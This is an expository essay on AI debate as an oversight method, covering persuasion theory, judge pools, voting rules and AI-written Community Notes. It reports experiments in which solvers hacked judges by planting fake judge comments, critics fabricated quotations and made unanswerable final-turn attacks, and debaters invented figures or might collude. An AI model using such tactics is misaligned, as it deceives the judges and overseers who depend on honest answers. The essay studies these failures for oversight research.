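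Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) apply this to a criminal trial in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if the probability reaches one half. A prosecutor working alone can design an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Incriminating evidence then makes guilt as likely as innocence, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants. A defence lawyer working alone would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both can investigate, the only equilibrium is full disclosure, and the judge convicts exactly the guilty 30%.

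This happens because each lawyer can add information but can't remove what the other has revealed. Their interests are opposed, so any further information that would change the average conviction rate would benefit one of them, who will reveal it. They stop only when more information wouldn't change that average.

That condition matters for how a developer rewards debaters. If the reward rises in exact proportion to the judge's probability for an answer, more information leaves the average reward unchanged when the judge updates beliefs correctly. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that with two opposed persuaders, any amount of disclosure is then an equilibrium, including none. With an ideal judge, this would apply to a reward equal to the judge's confidence, like the one Arnesen and colleagues used, but not to a reward for the verdict alone.

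A hidden judge can have the same effect as a confidence reward. The model covers receivers with private information if the persuaders' payoffs are averaged over the possible values of that information. Suppose each judge supports the ban if the probability that it saves lives is above a personal threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, expected wins are proportional to that probability, so neither debater gains on average from revealing more, just as a single sender doesn't when receivers' costs are evenly spread. If the pool has three types of judge, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, expected wins rise in steps and the debaters are again under pressure to disclose everything.

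The trial also assumes that investigating takes no resources and that the judge can process any amount of information, so neither lawyer can bury the other's evidence under useless messages. Debaters have limited space, and judges who favor long or confident arguments may well miss a relevant fact. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) assumes that each persuader can reveal only the quality of its own proposal, and finds that full disclosure arises only as the number of persuaders grows without limit. Debaters should therefore be free to present evidence about each other's answers. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which adding persuaders leaves the receiver worse off.

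Rivals may also want to keep the same secret. In a second version of the trial, the question is whether the CIA obtained a terrorist's confession legally or by torture, and both lawyers want to keep the answer from terrorist groups. If they care enough about keeping it secret, the judge may end up only 75% sure of the answer. Debaters in a zero-sum game shouldn't share such an interest, but Kenton and colleagues warn that two already misaligned AI systems could collude to fool the judge.

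*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a laboratory test of a similar model, in which two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did. Full disclosure would defeat an invented figure or a secret budget, but it still wouldn't settle the car ban, because a speech about freedom can win over liberty judges without hiding anything.

### Training against a critic

The 2026 experiments with critics all used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and one judge at a time. They are therefore evidence about whether a reply prevents judge hacking, but with only one judge, there were no neglected groups of judges for an opponent to appeal to.

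In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when the judge saw only its solution and at 74.7% when the judge also saw a reply from a critic trained alongside the solver. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. The gain is small and comes from a handful of runs. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic instead of declining as it did without one, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't need to know when to stop training.

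A solver trained without a critic learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. A solver trained with a critic did not do this late in training, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

Competition alone did not have the same effect as a reply. When the researchers had the judge pick the better of two solutions to a problem, the solver learned to hack the judge faster than when the judge saw a single solution. A rival solution gives the judge something to compare with the first, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the first.

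The critic's own methods were not always honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the judge rejected one, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. Without the word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to seeing the solution before replying, as in the car debate with a second speaker. They tolerate a critic that lies because only the solver's first answer is kept after training, and that answer has to withstand the strongest attack the critic can find.

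When the judge could not reason at length, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution and wrote its claims in capitals. The researchers then let the solver reply. The solver also used capitals and accused the critic of dishonesty, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and the solver became more accurate. Training with the weakened judge and this extra turn produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and only a critique.

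Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycles by matching solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Both sides improved at first, then seemed to level off about 40% through training, without clear cycling. This is weak evidence about whether a pool of judges would produce cycles, because a single judge with a consistent ranking of appeals can't produce one like the cycle among liberty, fairness and tradition.

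They contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a Qwen3 model as both solver and critic. That experiment used two judges in separate runs, a weaker Llama model and the same Qwen3 model. The solver's accuracy rose with both judges. With the Llama judge, it rose more when a critic took part than when the solver argued alone, but with the Qwen3 judge there was no such difference.

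The critics learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, a critic would first agree that a solution was correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judges accepted fewer and fewer correct solutions, and the decline was faster and steeper with the Llama judge. The solver could still improve, probably because a correct solution remained somewhat more likely to win than a wrong one. Each setting had only one run, and the researchers had limited how long the model could reason. Kenton and colleagues think they did this because the problems were otherwise too easy for the model.

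When Wells and colleagues let two debaters each propose an answer, the debaters often gave essentially the same solution and argued over trivial details. This resembles the convergence on equal access, except that in mathematics the debaters may converge because the answer is right. One fix Wells and colleagues suggest for the critic's last-turn attacks is to have both sides make their final statements at the same time.

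### Does the critic need to adapt?

Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, tried to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of optimising it. The researchers did not train any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model judged them. The researchers then calculated which solutions would win if either side used best-of-*N* sampling. With a very large number of attempts, this becomes minimax play:

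$$\max_a\min_c J(a,c),$$

where $J(a,c)$ is the judge's probability that solution $a$ is correct after reading critique $c$.

The main experiment used 28 questions from programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On some tasks, selecting solutions without a critic raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this overfitting in programming and formal proofs. But picking the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference to accuracy in any of the three areas. In a follow-up, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging over them, not from choosing the most damaging one. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

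In one programming question, a better critique led the judge to the right verdict with a wrong number. The solution used an incorrect formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two branches of one step each, the formula gives 6. One critic also calculated 6 and found no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critic said the answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. Even a concrete counterexample can therefore be wrong and still persuade a judge who hasn't checked it.

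These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without one. The methods may explain the difference. Best-of-*N* only selects among solutions the original model already writes, one question at a time, whereas a solver in training can discover a trick and use it on every question. When Kenton and colleagues trained on fewer problems, the solver's ability to persuade the judge generalised to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. A fixed critic might handle the first 20 attempts and still fail against a solver trained for thousands of steps to get past it. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its method would not have detected a small benefit from optimising the critic.

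A critic's usefulness also depends on what the judge does with the critique. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helped in three pairings of models, raising the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver's defence. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, and judges reached the same verdict without them in 94% to 99% of cases. But the debaters were untrained models, and a rebuttal may still matter when the critic is learning to bluff.

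In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and its presence made the judge less careful. One judge, gpt-oss-20b, checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what each side had said.

Suppose 30% of the judges in a pool check figures and the other 70% only summarise the speeches. If the opponent exposes the figure of 41 lives as invented, it wins back the 30%, but the figure may still persuade the other 70%. The debater for the ban would then have a reason to keep using it, and the opponent would have a reason to make up a figure of its own.

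## How do the make-up of the pool and the voting rule change which strategy wins?

When one judge drawn at random decides each debate, a debater that neglects a group of judges loses only that group's share of the verdicts. A developer who dislikes the arguments this produces can choose different judges or count their verdicts differently. The earlier pool has 60% liberty judges, 30% fairness judges and 10% traditionalists. Against a fixed opponent, the majority-targeted argument wins 80% of debates before liberty judges and 30% before each of the other two types. The hedged argument wins 62% before liberty judges, 60% before fairness judges and 45% before traditionalists, and the cross-judge argument wins 58% before each type. The table gives the debater's reward under five rules, with the best argument in bold.

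| Rule | Majority-targeted | Hedged | Cross-judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random judge | **0.600** | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Majority of three random judges | **0.648** | 0.644 | 0.619 |
| Majority of three, one of each type | 0.426 | 0.586 | **0.619** |
| All three agree, one of each type | 0.072 | 0.167 | **0.195** |
| Win rate with the least favourable type | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.58** |

Adding two more randomly drawn judges to the panel doesn't change how the strategies rank. The ranking reverses if the panel includes a judge of each type, or if the debater is scored only on the group of judges with which it does worst.

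### More judges from the same pool

If three randomly drawn judges vote independently, an argument with expected wins of $W$ gets a majority with probability

$$3W^2-2W^3.$$

An argument's chance of winning a majority of three random judges rises with its average $W$, so the argument with the best average still wins most often. This also holds for panels of 5 or 101 random judges, and when all the random judges must agree. A larger panel widens the differences between arguments. The majority-targeted argument leads the cross-judge argument by 2 points with one judge and by 2.9 points with three, which should make the majority-targeted argument slightly easier to find in training.

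The ranking can change with the number of judges if the opponent varies its speeches. In the earlier example of an opponent that tosses a coin to choose its reply, a speech about freedom won 60% of debates against either reply, while a speech about ambulance times won 100% against one and 40% against the other. With one judge, the ambulance speech leads by 70% to 60%. With three random judges it leads by 67.6% to 64.8%, and with five the freedom speech leads by 68.3% to 65.9%. A majority vote counts a narrow win the same as a unanimous one, so a large panel favours the speech that wins narrowly but reliably. The ranking stays the same if the opponent hears the speech and then picks the best reply, because by the formula above, adding judges changes neither which reply is best nor which speech does best against it.

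The result also depends on whether the three judges are drawn separately. If the developer draws one type and uses it for all three judges, perhaps by sampling one model three times with the same instructions, the hedged argument wins most often, at 64.3% of debates, against 62.4% for the targeted argument and 61.9% for the third. The majority vote raises the targeted argument's win rate with liberty judges from 80% to 90%, but lowers it with everyone else from 30% to 22%. Rewarding the debater with the fraction of votes it wins, as Kenton and colleagues did, would avoid this effect.

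### One seat for each type

With one judge of each type, the debater needs at least two of the three, whatever their shares of the pool. If it wins them with probabilities $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$, its chance of a majority is

$$w_Aw_B+w_Aw_C+w_Bw_C-2w_Aw_Bw_C.$$

The targeted argument does badly because it has to win over at least one of the two judges it neglects.

Most of this change comes from giving the types equal weight rather than from using a panel. If the developer kept a single judge but drew each type a third of the time, the arguments would win 46.7%, 55.7% and 58.0% of debates, which ranks them the same way as reserved seats do. A developer who knows the judges' types can therefore get the same ranking with one verdict per debate instead of three.

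The rules also change which judges the debater tries to win over next. Suppose it is using the targeted argument and could raise its win rate with one type of judge by one point. With one random judge, a point with liberty judges is worth six times as much as a point with traditionalists. With a majority of reserved seats, a point with traditionalists is worth 1.5 times as much as a point with liberty judges, because the other two judges are more likely to be split. If all three must agree, it is worth 2.7 times as much.

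Scoring by the worst group takes this to an extreme. A debater using the hedged argument would accept a fall from 62% to 50% with liberty judges in exchange for a rise from 45% to 46% with traditionalists. Across the whole pool, the fall subtracts 7.2 points and the rise adds 0.1.

### Vetoes, draws and rare rewards

A unanimity rule has to specify who wins when the judges disagree. If the ban fails unless all three support it, the opponent needs only one judge's vote, and it beats even the cross-judge argument 80% of the time. The debater for the ban therefore has to find an argument that works on every group, while its opponent can target whichever group is easiest to persuade. A group that makes up 10% of the pool can block the ban but can't pass it on its own.

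Counting a split panel as a draw, worth half a win to each side, removes this imbalance. The three arguments then score 0.49, 0.54 and 0.56, so the cross-judge argument is still the best. But a debater with a weak case now has a reason to aim for a split, possibly by appealing to a single group.

A strict rule also leaves the debater with few wins to learn from. If the debater starts with the targeted argument and needs the votes of all three reserved judges, it wins 7.2% of debates. If an algorithm compares eight speeches at a time, all eight would lose in about 55% of cases, and it would learn nothing from them. With twelve judges, an argument that wins each judge's vote 58% of the time would get a unanimous verdict in about 1 debate in 700.

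If traditionalists always vote against the ban, every argument scores zero under both unanimity and worst-group scoring, so the debater has nothing to learn from. A majority vote among the reserved seats still gives it a usable reward. The debater then has to win over both of the other judges, which the hedged argument does most often, at 37%, compared with 34% for the cross-judge argument and 24% for the targeted one.

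### Who counts as a group?

These rules protect only the groups the developer has thought of. Suppose the developer reserves seats by age, and every age group contains the same 60/30/10 mix of values. Each seat is then a random draw from the pool, and targeting the liberty majority wins again. Worst-group scoring also fails, because every age group has the same average.

The boundaries between groups can change which strategy wins, even when the developer groups judges by the right kind of difference. Suppose a developer sorts judges into liberty judges and everyone else, then draws from each group half the time. Fairness judges outnumber traditionalists three to one in the second group, so the hedged argument wins 56.25% of debates there. Its overall score is 59.1%, ahead of the cross-judge argument's 58.0%. It scored 55.7% and lost with three groups, but merging the fairness judges and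 traditionalists lets the debater neglect the traditionalists.

### How the majority rule affects a persuader

In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) studied a related problem in which a single politician tries to persuade several rational voters to pass a proposal. The politician designs a public test of the proposal's effects. The voters see the result, update their beliefs correctly and vote. The proposal passes if at least $k$ of them support it.

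One of their examples fits the car ban well. Suppose the city will spend the money from the ban in one of three districts, each equally likely, and one judge from each district votes. The district that gets the money gains 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each. With no further information, every judge expects to lose 0.3 and votes against the ban. If everyone learns which district will benefit, the judges from the other two vote it down.

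But the politician can arrange for the test to reveal only one of the two districts that won't get the money. The judges from the other two districts then each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they expect a small gain and vote in favour. The ban always passes by two votes to one, though which two judges support it depends on the test result, and all three districts lose 0.3 on average. This can't happen under unanimity, because each judge would need at least a 48% chance of winning, and three such chances add up to more than 100%.

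Assuming that a majority would reject the proposal without the test, Alonso and Câmara proved that the politician's influence never benefits a majority of voters under simple majority rule. It strictly harms a majority whenever the politician assembles different winning coalitions in this way.

Requiring more votes can also force the persuader to provide better evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the ban saves lives, and three judges will support it once they put that chance at 30%, 50% and 70% respectively. A persuader who needs two votes has to raise the judges' estimate to 50%. It can then win approval 60% of the time, like the prosecutor working alone in the earlier trial, and half of those approvals are mistakes. A persuader who needs all three votes has to raise the estimate to 70%, so it wins approval only 43% of the time, and 30% of those approvals are mistakes. The ban still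 passes whenever it would save lives, so even the most easily persuaded judge is better off with the stricter rule.

In this example, the judges rank the possible facts in the same order, and they would all agree if they knew the truth. Alonso and Câmara showed that under these two conditions, every voter prefers unanimity to any lower threshold. If only the first condition holds, a majority still prefers any supermajority rule to simple majority, but too high a threshold can block proposals that most voters would want. Disputes about values often don't meet the second condition. A liberty judge and a traditionalist may disagree about the ban even after learning everything about it. If they do, no evidence, however good, will produce a unanimous vote.

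The model also has no opponent. In the three-district example, an opponent who knew where the money was going could name the district, and the other two districts would vote no. Majority rule is therefore less dangerous in a debate than in this model, as long as the opponent has the facts and the judges believe what it says.

A large electorate may choose worse than a single voter if a persuader can send each voter different information. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) gives an example with two candidates, A and B, in which each voter starts with information that points to the better candidate 55% of the time. A persuader who benefits if A wins then sends each voter an individual message. When B is better, 55% of voters start with information favouring B, and 57% of those also get a message supporting B. Only voters with both vote for B, so B gets about 31% of the vote. A single voter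 would therefore choose correctly about 31% of the time, but a large electorate would almost never elect B.

In *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Heese and Lauermann (2019) proved more generally that a persuader in a large majority election can obtain any outcome it wants in at least one equilibrium, without detailed knowledge of the voters' preferences or the voting rule. Without the persuader, the election would choose as well as if every voter were fully informed.

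A debater can't use this method directly because it gives every judge the same speech, but the arithmetic of large electorates still applies. If a misleading speech leaves each judge with a 31% chance of reaching the right verdict, a majority of three independent judges reaches it only 23% of the time.

### Juries as a defence against judge hacking

Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for solutions to this kind of problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might reduce that risk but would not remove biases the jurors share. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also stress that a jury has to hold up against the worst claims a debater could find, not only average ones.

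The voting rule can make a shared bias more or less useful to the debater. Suppose an argument that cites an invented figure for lives saved wins 59% of debates with every type of judge. If one judge is drawn at random from the 60/30/10 pool, this argument does slightly worse than both the targeted and the hedged argument. Under reserved seats, unanimity or worst-group scoring, it does better than all three arguments in the table. A developer who adopts one of these rules to protect minorities may therefore push the debater towards deceiving every type of judge.

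If traditionalists check the figures, the invention wins 70% of debates before the other two types of judge but only 20% before traditionalists. With one random judge, it wins 65% of the time, more than any honest argument, because traditionalists are rare. With a seat reserved for traditionalists, it wins 57%, less than the cross-judge argument's 62%. Under worst-group scoring, it gets 0.20. So a rule that requires agreement across groups can defeat a trick if at least one group detects it, but the developer has to know which judges are in that group before reserving a seat for them.

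Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury in a 2026 study that included 507 human judges and many more AI verdicts. The debaters did not know what the judges believed. To form the human juries, the researchers afterwards sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority in these groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Both gains were statistically significant.

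These numbers measure debate's effect on groups, and voting may have added very little beyond the arithmetic of combining more accurate individual answers. Among the same 216 people, 19.9% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 6.9% switched the other way, so individual accuracy rose by 13 points. When individual accuracy is near 50%, the majority-vote formula for three random judges turns each point of individual improvement into 1.5 points for the group. That predicts a gain of 19.5 points, and the observed gain was 19.4.

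The make-up of the group affected accuracy more than the debate did. Groups in which most members had started with a true general belief about the topic were right 83.3% of the time after the debate, up from 66.7% before it. Groups in which most members had started with a false belief improved from 19.4% to 41.7%. With 36 groups of each kind, neither improvement was statistically significant on its own.

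Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from larger panels of AI judges. After the debate, majority votes were right 53.8% of the time with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 56.3% with seven. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 55.3% and 62.1%, but the seven-judge panels had already been right 63.1% of the time before the debate. We would expect roughly this result if the judges shared most of their errors.

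Discussion among the AI judges helped only when the panel contained different models. It raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, while in panels of identical models accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change too small to be reliable. Judges in the minority gave up correct views more often than they corrected mistaken ones in the identical panels, and less often in the mixed panels.

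The mixed panels combined five models, and the researchers gave each judge a persona with a religion, race, political affiliation and other attributes, so the benefit of mixing could have come from the models, the personas or both. The study did not test voting by mixed panels, which would be the closest match to reserved seats.

One finding counts against asking reserved judges to deliberate until they agree. When Carro and colleagues required identical AI judges to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. A traditionalist who gave in that often would have a much weaker veto than the table assumes, and a debater could learn to ignore that judge. Having the judges vote separately would avoid this.

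### When the comparison depends on the mix

The make-up of a pool can also affect how useful debate appears. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about the disease. In 448 sessions they questioned two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides, and in another 448 they questioned a single consultant assigned to argue for the right answer about half the time.

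| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics, so changing the mix of judges would barely affect that gain. It would, however, change debate's lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. The paper's abstract can give the impression that these two figures are debate's own improvement in accuracy. Debate's expected lead would be about 13 points in a pool with 80% mainstream judges and 7 points in one with 80% sceptics. The second estimate is especially uncertain because the lead among sceptics was not statistically significant.

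The two groups differed most when a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer. Mainstream judges abandoned the correct answer in 60.5% of these sessions and sceptics in 39.1%. Mainstream judges were much harder to mislead when an opponent was present, going from right to wrong in 8.6% of all their debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of all their consultancy sessions. On factual questions, a competent opponent may therefore make different types of judge respond more alike, which would give a debater less reason to target one type.

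Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge debates while playing people with these beliefs and backgrounds. The simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Their higher accuracy is useful if the aim is accurate verdicts, but it may make them a poor substitute for a human pool, because they may not share the weaknesses of the people they imitate.

### Community Notes

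A rule that rewards agreement across groups already operates on the social network X. In its Community Notes programme, users write short notes correcting misleading posts and other users rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe the core of the scoring method. The algorithm predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

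$$r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this user is. The product $f_u\cdot f_n$ measures how well the note fits the user's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's score and measures its appeal to people in general. The formula has nearly the same form as the earlier one for a judge's leaning, which separated an argument's effect on everyone, $b(x)$, from its extra effect on one type, $c_i(x)$. A writer cannot raise a note's score through $c_i(x)$.

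Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to another. Note A appeals to 90% of the large camp and 20% of the small one, while note B appeals to 60% of each. Note A has the higher average, 76% against 60%. If the algorithm places the camps at +1 and −1 on its scale of viewpoints, it splits A's ratings into a general appeal of 55% and a viewpoint effect of plus or minus 35 points. B then scores higher, because its general appeal is 60%.

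The ratings alone don't determine the midpoint of the scale, so the real algorithm needs a further rule to fix it. If the algorithm placed the camps at +0.5 and −1.5, the same ratings would give A a general appeal of 72.5%, and A would beat B. A developer who infers groups from behaviour doesn't have to name them, but the choice of midpoint can still decide which note wins.

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these systems at SpaceXAI and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained further on data about which notes people had found helpful. Other models predict how raters will respond and discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. The system writes each note without information about which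 users will rate it, so its task resembles arguing before a hidden judge under a cross-group rule.

In June 2026, this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone, while using 22% of the ratings. About a year after the first AI writers joined, the daily number of notes shown had risen by 86%. So an AI system can learn to write notes that regularly win agreement from a divided audience.

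But much of its success depends on choosing which posts to submit notes on. In the largest stream of posts, the system drafted notes for 76,787 posts, submitted notes on 8,981 of them and had a note shown on 946. It also checks early ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, which helps explain why it uses so few ratings. A debater has to argue whatever question it gets, and can't withdraw a speech after seeing the first judge's reaction.

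Li and colleagues had anticipated this kind of training. They proposed a reward model that predicts how different kinds of users would rate a note, then calculates the note's general appeal from those predictions. They warned that maximising this score could lead AI writers to settle on a single bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggested rewarding some novelty as well to prevent this.

A field test gives slight support to this worry. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that 13.1% of one AI writer's notes were rated helpful enough to show, compared with 18.0% of human notes. But raters rejected 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human ones, and the average scores were almost the same. Notes that raters neither strongly liked nor strongly disliked would produce this pattern, but so would notes with fewer ratings, and the AI notes received fewer because they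 arrived later.

The other risk that Li and colleagues describe, "helpfulness hacking", applies more directly to debate. An AI writer could learn to produce wrong notes that seem neutral and well sourced and that raters from every camp accept. Miller and colleagues measured their system by its ratings and did not check whether the notes were true. They cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined.

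Li and colleagues suggest debate as one safeguard. Before people rated a note, one AI system would look for errors in its sources and reasoning while another defended it. This would add the opponent that Community Notes lacks, and the raters would still need to agree across viewpoints. The critic could stop a false note that appeals to both camps by showing them the error. But it would be addressing the same mixed audience, so it would have the same reasons to target, hedge or bluff.
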